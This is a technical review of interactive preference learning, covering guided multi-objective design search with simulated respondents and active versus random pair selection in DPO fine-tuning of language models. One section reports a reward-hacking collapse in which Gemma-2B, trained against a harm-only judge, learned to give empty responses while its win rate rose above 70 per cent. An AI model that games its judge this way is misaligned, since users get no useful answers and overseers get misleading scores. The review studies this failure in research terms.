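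| Method | Choice of questions | Best design, 4 objectives | Average design, 4 objectives | Best design, 5 objectives | Average design, 5 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadt and colleagues' tree | active | 7% worse | 41% better | 22% worse | 34% better |
| Gaussian process | active | 76% worse | 48% better | 109% worse | 53% better |
| DT-EMOA | random | 131% worse | 43% better | 184% worse | 43% better |

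All three methods produced a better average design than the unguided search, but a worse best design. The average improved because the guided populations no longer contained designs from parts of the front that the respondent dislikes. The best design was worse because the unguided search covers the whole front and almost always has something close to the respondent's favourite. Quadt and colleagues point out that even when a guided search narrows to nearly the right region, the favourite can lie just outside it.

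Which score matters more depends on how many designs the respondent can look at in the end. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that disutilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the unguided population and between 0.1 and 0.3 in the guided one. If the respondent looks at $k$ randomly chosen designs and takes the best, its average disutility is $1/(k+1)$ from the unguided population and $0.1 + 0.2/(k+1)$ from the guided one. With one design, the averages are 0.50 unguided and 0.20 guided. They are equal at seven designs, and with 20 they are 0.05 and 0.11. A busy person is therefore better off with the narrowed search, but someone who can examine the population carefully, or has software to help, may be better off without it.

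The percentages look alarming partly because the best designs have disutilities close to zero. On WFG4, a five-objective benchmark, the median disutility of the best designs was 0.027 for Quadt and colleagues' tree, 0.094 for the Gaussian process and 0.042 for DT-EMOA. The averages were 0.154, 0.130 and 0.102. The Gaussian process's best design was thus only slightly better than DT-EMOA's average one, which suggests that the Gaussian process's population had often gathered in the wrong place.

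Quadt and colleagues' tree-based method lost less because its search narrowed less. With more objectives, its final population covered a much larger part of the front than those of the other two methods. With five objectives, its best design was significantly better than DT-EMOA's in 72 of 80 combinations of problem and utility, and significantly better than the Gaussian process's in 52. However, its average design was significantly worse than theirs in 41 and 55 combinations, respectively. Quadt and colleagues did not test their method without the archive, so it is unclear how much the archive contributed. They also scored only the final population, so showing the respondent the archive at the end might recover some of the loss with little extra effort.

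The results don't suggest that active questions caused the losses. DT-EMOA, which chose its designs at random, lost the most, even though with four objectives the respondent ranked five designs per round, which provides more information than four separate comparisons. But the methods differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to active selection. DT-EMOA runs on NSGA-II, while the other two use versions of its successor, NSGA-III, which works better with many objectives. On some problems, DT-EMOA's population was also far from the front before the first question. A fair test would run the same tree with active and with random questions, which Quadt and colleagues did not do.

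### Simulated respondents with more realistic preferences

Researchers in this field call simulated respondents machine decision makers. *Machine Decision Makers as a Laboratory for Interactive EMO* (2015) proposed using them to test interactive evolutionary multi-objective optimization (EMO). A method may do well in such tests simply because the simulated preferences suit it.

Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Knowles (2021), in *Realistic Utility Functions Prove Difficult for State-of-the-Art Interactive Multiobjective Algorithms*, tested two leading methods with an S-shaped utility function from behavioural economics. With such a function, an improvement may matter a great deal in one part of the range and hardly at all in another. Neither method consistently found the respondent's favourite design, even on problems with only two or three objectives.

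Quadt and colleagues used four versions of a similar utility, named after the researcher Theodor Stewart, as well as the Chebyshev utility. In two of the Stewart versions, a gain on one objective readily makes up for a loss on another. In the other two, it does so only to a limited extent, and falling short of a demanding reference level on an objective has a strong effect on the utility. Within each pair, one version has a sharp threshold and the other a gradual one.

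DT-EMOA did worst on the two types of respondent that resist trade-offs. When the three methods were ranked by the best design each found, its average ranks were 2.92 and 2.89, so it was almost always last. For these respondents, nearly every design in the broad middle of the front is fine, but losses are steep at both ends. An increase of 0.1 in cabin intrusion, on a scale from 0 to 1, may make no difference in the middle but ruin a design near one end. DT-EMOA uses only the difference between two designs, not their positions on the front, so no tree it could learn would fit both cases. A learner that assumes people judge by summed rewards fails in the same way when they judge by regret.

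Quadt and colleagues' tree uses the values themselves and had average ranks of 1.17 and 1.21 on these two types. It did poorly on two benchmarks, DTLZ5 and DTLZ6, where the front is essentially a curve through a space with more dimensions. Every split in the tree runs parallel to an axis, so its boxes fit such a curve badly.

Simulated preferences are becoming more elaborate. *Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Following Stochastic Machine Learning-Based Decision-Makers* (Yadav and Deb, 2026) uses machine learning models whose choices are partly random. Simulations don't replace a test with people, which Quadt and colleagues leave to future work. Such a test could help show whether a readable model is a safeguard. A respondent who reads in the tree that good cars have a certain range of weights might object immediately, whereas nothing in a Gaussian process would prompt the objection.

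### Adding noise to the answers

In a supplementary experiment, Quadt and colleagues made the respondents inconsistent by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each design's disutility before each comparison. All three methods got worse as the noise increased but were fairly robust to moderate amounts.

This noise causes more errors on near-ties. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the respondent is wrong 1.7 per cent of the time when two designs differ by 0.3 and 36 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.05. The designs become more alike as the population narrows, so the error rate rises during the session. By then, most mistakes do little damage because the designs being compared are similar in quality.

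Early questions can also be near-ties. The two extreme designs in the table, at 0.01 and 0.99, differ by only 0.031, so a respondent with this much noise would pick the worse one 41 per cent of the time. That answer decides which half of the front the population moves to, so an error here matters much more than an error in a near-tie between similar designs, even though the respondent would hardly prefer one extreme to the other.

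The robustness result is also less reassuring because the methods missed the best design even without noise. Further mistakes can do less harm to a search that has already settled in the wrong region. The noise also did not depend on the designs, unlike the errors of a person who overlooks one objective every time.

More exploration helped when answers were noisy. Quadt and colleagues compared different values of $\lambda$, the setting that favours refining the current region. With error-free answers, a very high value gave a best design only 0.03 worse than a balanced value did and improved the average by 0.21, so they considered it the better compromise. With noisy answers ($\sigma = 0.1$), the balanced value gave a best design 0.15 better than the very high value did, without worsening the average. Noise makes it less certain that the search has found the right region, so refining that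 region is less likely to help.

### When the respondent's preferences change

People may also change their minds as they learn what is possible, which researchers call preference drift. A designer might first ask for the lightest car, then lose interest in weight after seeing how much safety a few extra kilograms can add. In the system's data, the designer's early answers then look like errors, although they were right at the time.

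Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, simulated this with problems that had 4, 10 or 20 objectives, of which the respondent initially cared about two. In each of nine rounds, the respondent ranked five designs. In the third round, the preferences changed once. If $a$ is an objective that mattered before and $b$ is one that did not, the respondent now judged designs by

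$$\tilde z_a = (1-\gamma)\,z_a + \gamma\, z_b, \qquad \tilde z_b = (1-\gamma)\,z_b + \gamma\, z_a.$$

Nothing changes if $\gamma = 0$, and the two objectives swap roles completely if $\gamma = 1$. The researchers did not tell the system when the change happened or how large it was.

They compared three ways of treating old answers: keeping all of them, keeping only those from the latest round, and discarding old ones only when the objectives that seemed to matter had changed. Ranking five designs gives ten comparisons, so a system that keeps everything has 20 outdated comparisons and 10 current ones after the third round, and 20 of each after the fourth. Current comparisons outnumber outdated ones only from the fifth round on, and until then the population may keep evolving towards the old region. A system that keeps only the latest round never has more than ten comparisons to learn from.

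In the experiments, keeping only the latest answers worked worst at every severity of drift, including when preferences did change. Discarding old answers only after detecting a change produced the best final designs and held up best under severe drift. Losing good information apparently did more harm than keeping some bad information.

Some searches did not recover fully. On DTLZ7, a benchmark whose front consists of many separate pieces, the average utility of the best design (higher is better in this study) fell from 0.977 after the third round to 0.878 after the fourth and had only reached 0.907 by the ninth. This version of the system used a fixed number of objectives. Another version, which began with all the objectives and dropped those that seemed irrelevant, was worse before the change, at 0.821, but ended at 0.948.

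These figures give only a rough idea of the effect of drift because they average over all severities, including no drift, and the scores before and after the change refer to different preferences. On another group of problems with a rugged landscape, utility rose after the third round, from 0.729 to 0.780.

The same work describes another way the system can lose an objective. The system judges whether the respondent cares about an objective by checking how that objective's values relate to the ranking. If all five designs have the same crash deceleration because the search has settled on one value, that relation disappears and the system may drop deceleration as irrelevant. The delivery agent that stopped cleaning had the same problem.

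Shavarani and colleagues dealt with this by adding 1 per cent noise to values that were the same in all the designs shown. This improved the results on DTLZ7 and the rugged problems but made little difference on two others, where the values were close to zero and the added noise was therefore tiny. The remedy is crude because the noise carries no information about the respondent's preferences and only makes it possible for the objective to stay in the search.

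### Bringing back discarded designs

Discarding outdated answers doesn't bring back the designs that the search threw away because of them. Shavarani and colleagues report that Taylor, Li and Chan (2019), in *Improving Algorithm Response to Preference Changes in Multiobjective Optimisation Using Archives*, found that a drastic change of preferences can slow the search or leave it stuck in a local optimum. Taylor, Li and Chan therefore keep earlier designs in an archive. When the region of interest moves, their system adds to the population the archived designs closest to the new region.

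This works only if the archive holds something useful near the new region. In Quadt and colleagues' method, new designs descend from the current population, so once the population has moved away, archived designs elsewhere mostly stop improving. They may already be on the Pareto front if the problem is easy, but on a hard problem they may be well short of it. Comparing them with a highly refined design from the current region would then understate how good designs in their region could be, and the respondent could answer correctly and still send the search back to the wrong region.

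Another approach is to search outside the region on purpose. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which users state limits instead of comparing designs. A doctor planning internal radiotherapy for cervical cancer might aim for more than 95 per cent coverage of the tumour, insist on at least 90 per cent, and set similar limits for the dose to the bladder. The system searches within these limits, and the user adjusts them after seeing what is possible. It also tests plans just beyond the limits and points out good ones that the user would otherwise never see.

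Chen and colleagues report that their system increased users' confidence in their decisions. That is good only if the check finds the better options, because a search that has narrowed around the wrong region can also make people confident. The design does at least address the right problem, because respondents can't ask for an option they don't know exists, and fewer errors or better questions about the current population wouldn't reveal it.

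### Starting points and paths

Neumann and Nguyen, in *On the Impact of Utility Functions in Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization*, prove that a search can get stuck even when the respondent answers every question correctly. Their example is a packing problem with two objectives, high profit and low weight. In the 100-item case, one item has a profit of 100 and a weight of 99, and each of the other 99 has a profit and a weight of 1. The algorithm keeps one selection at a time, changes it at random, and asks the respondent to choose between the old and new selections whenever neither dominates the other.

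The respondent has a Chebyshev utility with equal weights. The best choice is to pack only the large item, which gives a profit of 100 for a weight of 99. But if the random starting selection doesn't include the large item, the algorithm may add small ones until it has all 99. The respondent then prefers this selection to any partial exchange, because adding the large item while keeping some of the small ones makes the load too heavy, and removing small items without adding the large one loses profit. To escape, the algorithm would have to swap all 99 small items for the large one in a single step. Neumann and Nguyen show that the algorithm gets stuck in this way with a probability that doesn't vanish as the number of items grows, and that the expected time to escape then grows exponentially.

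The problem is easy with a weighted sum instead of the Chebyshev utility. Whether an item is worth its weight then doesn't depend on the rest of the selection, so the algorithm can get each item right separately. The search gets trapped because of the shape of the respondent's preferences and because the algorithm keeps no alternative in memory. The trap is mild, since the 99 small items together weigh the same as the large one, yield a profit of 99 instead of 100, and give the respondent the same utility. The proof shows that a search can get stuck even when the answers contain no errors, but not how much worse this makes the results in practice.

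The path a search takes may change a person's preferences as well as where the search goes. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a 1997 paper by Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius that drew on practical experience and experiments with human subjects. They reported that the solution a person chooses may depend on the starting point and on the order in which they see the alternatives. People also made mistakes, returned to options they had rejected, and learned what they wanted only along the way. One possible reason the path matters is that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Someone who starts from a light car may see each extra kilogram as a loss, while someone who starts from a safe car may see any reduction in safety as a loss.

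If so, two sessions with the same person could end in different regions even if neither contained an error. The respondent would have no fixed favourite, so the best-design score that Quadt and colleagues use would have no clear meaning. Simulated respondents can't reveal this, because their utility is the same wherever the search begins. Running the search twice with a real person, from different starting points, would reveal it, but that doubles the number of questions, and any difference could come from the person or from the algorithm.

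Korhonen and Wallenius also found that people often stop after a few rounds, perhaps because they are satisfied or tired. Ceyhan's experiments show that stopping early can mean missing the best solution. They used ParetoChat, a system in which users ask for new solutions in ordinary language, such as one "between" two earlier ones, and a language model played the user. On packing problems with three objectives, the simulated user found the best solution in 1 of 30 runs, after looking at about 6 solutions on average. When the instructions told it to try at least 15 times, it succeeded in 9 of 30, after looking at about 11. With four objectives, the number of successful runs rose from 5 to 7. The better solutions were still available to the search in these runs, but the simulated user stopped asking before reaching them.

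## Fine-tuning language models: active selection against random selection

Developers teach language models which kinds of response people want by comparing pairs of responses. This usually takes thousands of comparisons, against 50 for MORAL's delivery agent, so active selection could save a lot of work. Whether it does depends on whether the system is learning a whole way of writing or just one user's trade-off weights.

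Many of these experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model in training answers prompt $x$ with response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the same probability for a frozen copy from before the training. DPO treats

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

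as the reward of the response, puts the rewards of both responses into the Bradley–Terry formula, and adjusts the model so that the observed answers become more probable. Suppose training has made response A twice as likely as before and response B half as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward gap is $0.1 \times \log 4 = 0.14$, which implies a 53 per cent chance that the respondent prefers A. In online DPO, the current model also writes the responses, so the queries are on-policy.

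### Why confident predictions seemed worth testing

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a two-step selection rule. The system first finds the prompts on which the model is most uncertain what to write, by sampling several responses to each prompt and averaging their negative log-probabilities. From those prompts, it then picks the pairs of responses with the largest gap in DPO reward.

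The second step follows from how DPO learns. If the reward gap is $s$, an answer that agrees with it updates the model with strength proportional to $1/(1+e^{s})$, and an answer that contradicts it with strength proportional to $1/(1+e^{-s})$. At a gap of 3, these values are about 0.05 and 0.95. The model therefore learns most from pairs where it is confidently wrong, which are common early in training. The 2024 paper reports faster learning and better final performance with this rule.

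The same arithmetic makes the rule risky when answers are noisy. At a gap of 3, one mistaken answer shifts the model as much as 20 correct ones. If respondents get such pairs wrong more than about 5 per cent of the time, their answers will on balance shrink a correct gap.

### Seventeen of 27 comparisons in favour of random pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared this rule with choosing pairs at random in online DPO. The researchers trained four models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, be helpful or follow instructions, using 10,000 examples for each task. AI judges answered all the questions: a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), a safety-specific one (Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5. Both strategies had the same number of labelled pairs and 625 training steps, and the researchers ran each combination three times.

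The main measure was the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. On instruction following, the 7-billion-parameter model reached win rates of 53 to 58 per cent with random pairs and 49 to 52 per cent with active ones, so active selection improved it little, if at all.

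Each cycle of collecting answers and training on them took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. Active selection used just as many answers here and had no consistent advantage. The extra time would be reasonable if the answers came from expensive experts and active selection needed fewer of them.

### Models that fell silent

Oh and colleagues also measured general ability with seven standard benchmarks, because a model can get higher scores from its judge while getting worse at other tasks. The table lists every combination in which the average benchmark score fell by more than 9 percentage points under either strategy.

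| Task | Model | Judge | Change, random | Change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | DeBERTa | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| Instructions | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Instructions | Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | −10.4 | −0.7 |
| Instructions | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | −9.4 | −9.5 |
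| Instructions | Gemma-2B | Skywork | −9.6 | −9.4 |

For Gemma-2B on harmlessness, active selection prevented the collapses that occurred in some runs with random selection. The researchers see this as its clearest benefit, but the evidence may come from very few runs. In the first row, the standard deviation for random selection was 15.9 points, about what would result if one run lost 28 points and two barely changed. On instruction following, models collapsed with active selection too.

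In one of the collapses, Gemma-2B was trained on answers from the judge Beaver, and its responses shrank from 206 characters on average to 59 after 200 steps and 4 after 300. From step 500 on, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70 per cent. An empty response can't be harmful, so a judge that scores only harm may well prefer it. This is a patterned error, and collecting more answers from the same judge would only have reinforced it.

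It also ended in premature convergence. When both responses in a pair are empty, their DPO rewards are equal whatever the model's parameters, so no answer can change the model. The delivery agent that stopped cleaning was stuck in the same way, but only on one objective. The active rule may delay this, because it favours prompts that still get varied responses and gives identical responses a gap of zero. The experiment did not test how the rule protects against premature convergence.

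### What a varied pool does for random selection

In MORAL, random on-policy queries did poorly, but here they did at least as well as active ones. Oh and colleagues suggest that this is because the possible questions are already varied. A language model's output is partly random, so two responses to the same prompt can differ in length, tone and content, and each new prompt brings a new subject. By contrast, a delivery agent that has settled into a routine makes nearly the same run every time.

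Active selection can save the most questions when few pairs in the pool are useful. Suppose a share $f$ of the pairs are useful and the rest add no information. Random selection finds a useful pair every $1/f$ questions on average, while a perfect active rule finds one with every question. If 5 per cent of pairs are useful, active selection can save up to 95 per cent of the questions. If 80 per cent are useful, it can save at most 20 per cent, and an imperfect rule may save none.

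The paper's second explanation is that these models can already write good responses after their earlier training, so fine-tuning mostly adjusts their style. The experiments don't separate the two explanations. A further experiment could make the pool less varied, for instance by having the model choose its words less randomly, and check whether active selection then outperforms random selection.

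The result covers only one active rule, and models much larger than 7 billion parameters might behave differently. We can also learn little from it about noisy answers, because the researchers never varied the error rate. Comparing the weak and strong judges comes closest to doing so, but they differ in the qualities they reward as well as in how often they err.

The harmlessness and helpfulness tests drew on HH-RLHF, but AI judges answered the questions during the DPO training. People would probably have given much noisier answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 per cent of the human answers in HH-RLHF are wrong, compared with 6 per cent of the AI answers in UltraFeedback. The 39 per cent is uncertain, since people can disagree about which response is better without anyone being wrong.

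### When the pool contains good and bad writers

Another active rule can do much better than random selection if the pool is different. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 language models of very different quality respond to the same prompts, and an AI judge scored the selected responses. They used the comparisons to fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters by DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The fine-tuning column averages four benchmarks.

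| Rule | Which two responses it compares | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two that are both likely to be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | One that is likely good and one that is likely bad | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |
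| DeltaQwen | A large model's and a small model's, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For fine-tuning, selecting uncertain comparisons worked worse than selecting at random, while selecting pairs with large gaps in quality worked much better. DRTS and DeltaUCB, which look for these large gaps, produced better results with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000.

The last row is the most surprising because DeltaQwen involves no questions. The large model's response is assumed to be better. A pair whose answer is already known provides no information gain, but it is still useful in DPO because it trains the model to write more like one response and less like the other. A reward model, however, has to judge all kinds of responses, and for that task DeltaQwen did far worse than random selection. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to its lack of variety.

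This may also explain why large gaps did not help in online DPO. Both responses there come from the same model, so even the pair with the largest gap may differ little in quality.

Melikidze and colleagues argue that pairs of responses with a larger gap in strength give a less noisy training signal than pairs of similar strength. This is plausible if respondents err mostly on near-ties, but the experiment did not vary the noise. Zhao and Jun recommend near-ties instead, because they aim to rank every pair correctly.

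### Choosing the objective along with the pair

With several objectives, a respondent may have to judge the same pair of responses separately for each one, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and each judgement takes effort. OGC-DPO, the method in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, therefore chooses a pair and an objective together. A respondent might then judge which of two responses is more helpful without also judging which is safer.

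For a pair $z$ and an objective $k$, the score is

$$u_k(z) = |q(z) - p_k(z)| \times \text{novelty}_k(z).$$

Here $q(z)$ is the probability, implied by the model's DPO rewards, that the first response is preferred, and $p_k(z)$ is a separate estimate of the probability that the judge prefers it on objective $k$. Suppose $q$ is 0.5, and the estimates are 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.55 for harmlessness. The gaps are 0.4 and 0.05, so the system favors asking about helpfulness. If $q$ and $p_k$ are both 0.5, the score is zero, even though the answer is maximally uncertain. As with DeltaUCB, the aim is to change the model rather than to resolve uncertainty.

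Novelty falls as the system asks more questions that would push the model in the same direction on the same objective. In a simplified case with one direction, the score of a question with a gap of 0.4 drops from 0.4 to 0.18 after 25 similar questions. The system tracks this separately for each objective, so a pair can have low novelty for helpfulness and still be useful for harmlessness.

The researchers tested OGC-DPO on three models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using reward models as judges and 300 answers in each of six rounds. Each figure below is the average reward over all objectives, and the number after the slash is the result for random selection.

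| Dataset | Objectives | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2 | 10.72 / 9.37 | 8.71 / 8.27 | 9.66 / 9.42 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 80.01 / 79.69 | 78.70 / 78.05 | 75.46 / 75.22 |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 69.55 / 69.46 | 69.67 / 69.38 | 67.97 / 67.86 |

OGC-DPO was ahead in every comparison, but mostly by less than half a point on the last two datasets. Two older active methods, APO and the one from *ActiveDPO* (2025), scored below random selection in 12 of 18 comparisons. They were at a disadvantage because they had to get a judgement on every objective for each pair they chose, so with five objectives, 300 answers covered only 60 pairs.

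No experiment in the paper varied the noise, but the labels did contain errors. The simulated respondent drew its answers from the Bradley–Terry formula, using the reward models' raw scores. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the scores in the table are 100 times the raw ones, so a 5-point difference between two responses is a raw gap of 0.05, and the respondent prefers the better one only 51 per cent of the time. Many of the answers on these two datasets may therefore have been close to random, which would help explain why all the methods performed so similarly. However, GPT-4o usually preferred the trained models' responses to the starting models' in around 60 per cent of cases, so the answers may have contained more information than this calculation suggests.

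OGC-DPO normally uses the random answers from its first round to train its estimates $p_k$. When the researchers skipped that step, the system chose later questions using poor estimates, and the average reward was lower in every round. Most of this gap closed over time on two datasets, but it grew on HelpSteer. In a separate test, the researchers excluded pairs on which the objectives disagreed, such as a reply that reveals a senator's home address and one that refuses to. This lowered the average reward in all nine cases. A person can consistently prefer the first reply for helpfulness and the second for safety, so a filter that treats such answers as noise would remove useful information.

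OGC-DPO gives every objective the same weight and trains one model for everyone. It doesn't learn trade-off weights, so it can't settle on the wrong ones.

### A direct test of active questions with wrong answers

AMPLe, from *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024), does learn trade-off weights. It assumes that a user values a response by a weighted sum of qualities such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. Existing reward models score each quality, so AMPLe only has to find the weights. Like MORAL, it picks questions by volume removal, but it chooses from 1,000 pairs of responses written for many different weights, so the pool doesn't narrow as the system learns.

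AMPLe's update also differs from MORAL's. It is the update from the single-weight example, which assumes the same error rate $\gamma$ on every question, however large the reward gap. Under this model, the respondent's indecision adds the same uncertainty to every answer, so volume removal and information gain choose the same question, and volume removal no longer favors uninformative near-ties. AMPLe excludes pairs with identical rewards.

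The researchers tested actively and randomly selected questions with both this update and the ordinary Bradley–Terry one. Their simulated respondents either made no mistakes or followed the Bradley–Terry formula and erred mostly on near-ties. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in the text-summarising task for which the learned weights predicted a different answer from the true weights. In this task, the second kind of respondent would get about 23 per cent of the pairs in the pool wrong.

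| Update | Questions | No errors, after 20 | No errors, after 100 | With errors, after 20 | With errors, after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | random | 15.7 | 13.7 | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| Bradley–Terry | active | 25.6 | 3.1 | 25.7 | 6.4 |
| Fixed error rate | random | 4.4 | 1.4 | 11.6 | 8.3 |
| Fixed error rate | active | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 2.8 |

This comparison was missing from the MORAL experiment, which never combined random questions with wrong answers. With the fixed-error update, wrong answers worsened the results of active selection by 5.4 points after 20 questions and those of random selection by 7.2 points. After 100 questions, the differences were 2.6 and 6.9 points. On a second task, a chat assistant, wrong answers affected active selection more after 20 questions, by 3.2 points against 0.5 for random selection. Active selection still made fewer wrong predictions there,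 3.5 per cent against 5.4. Active selection was therefore not consistently more sensitive to errors, and it led to better weights with or without wrong answers.

In the Bradley–Terry rows, active selection was about 10 points worse than random selection after 20 questions, even though every answer was right. It had overtaken random selection by question 100, but someone who stopped after 20 would have had poor weights because of the active questions. The learner's model was wrong here because it assumed errors were more likely on close calls, and the respondent made none.

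Oh, Lee and Ok prove that this kind of mismatch can also make random selection fail permanently. Suppose the true weights are 0.1 and 0.9. In most pairs, the second response is better by 1 on the first quality and equal on the other, so the respondent always picks it. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that someone with a weight of 0.1 would pick it only 52 per cent of the time, so fitting the model to these consistent choices pushes the estimated weight much higher. The pool also contains a second kind of pair, which has the opposite effect. If there are 19 pairs of the first kind for each one of the second, the estimate settles on weights of 1 and 0, however many perfect answers the system receives.

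AMPLe's guarantee requires $\gamma$ to be higher than the respondent's error rate on the hardest question in the pool. If the respondent is nearly guessing when two options are almost tied, that rate is close to one half, and AMPLe would learn very slowly with $\gamma$ set that high. In a separate test with error-free answers, AMPLe worked well with $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 0.3. All the respondents were simulated and had fixed weights, so the results don't cover people who judge by another rule or change their minds.

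### Fifteen questions for real users

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents PReF, a system that also infers a user's weights from comparisons but first learns which qualities matter. It analyses many users' answers to find a small number of base rewards, six or eight in the main experiments, whose weighted sums reproduce those users' preferences. It then only needs to infer the weights for a new user.

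PReF selects the question whose predicted reward gap is most uncertain given the earlier answers. In this calculation, an earlier question with an expected gap of zero counts about five and a half times as much as one with a gap of 3, because the answer reveals little about the exact weights when one response is strongly favoured. In simulations, 15 actively selected questions worked as well as more than 40 randomly selected ones. The simulated users were language models playing roles, such as someone who likes long, formal responses. Each judged every pair in both orders, which reduces errors from favouring the first response. None of the tests added noise to the answers.

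Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Each answered 15 actively selected questions and then compared personalized responses with ordinary ones from GPT-4o. Participants preferred the personalized responses 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 57 to 77 per cent. Some almost always preferred them, while others were close to indifferent.

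Fifteen answers from real people, despite any mistakes, were therefore enough to produce something useful. But no volunteers answered random questions, so the study doesn't show that actively choosing the questions helped. It also didn't give anyone responses tailored to another person's weights. The system made each personalized response by revising the ordinary one, so people may have preferred it partly because it had been revised.
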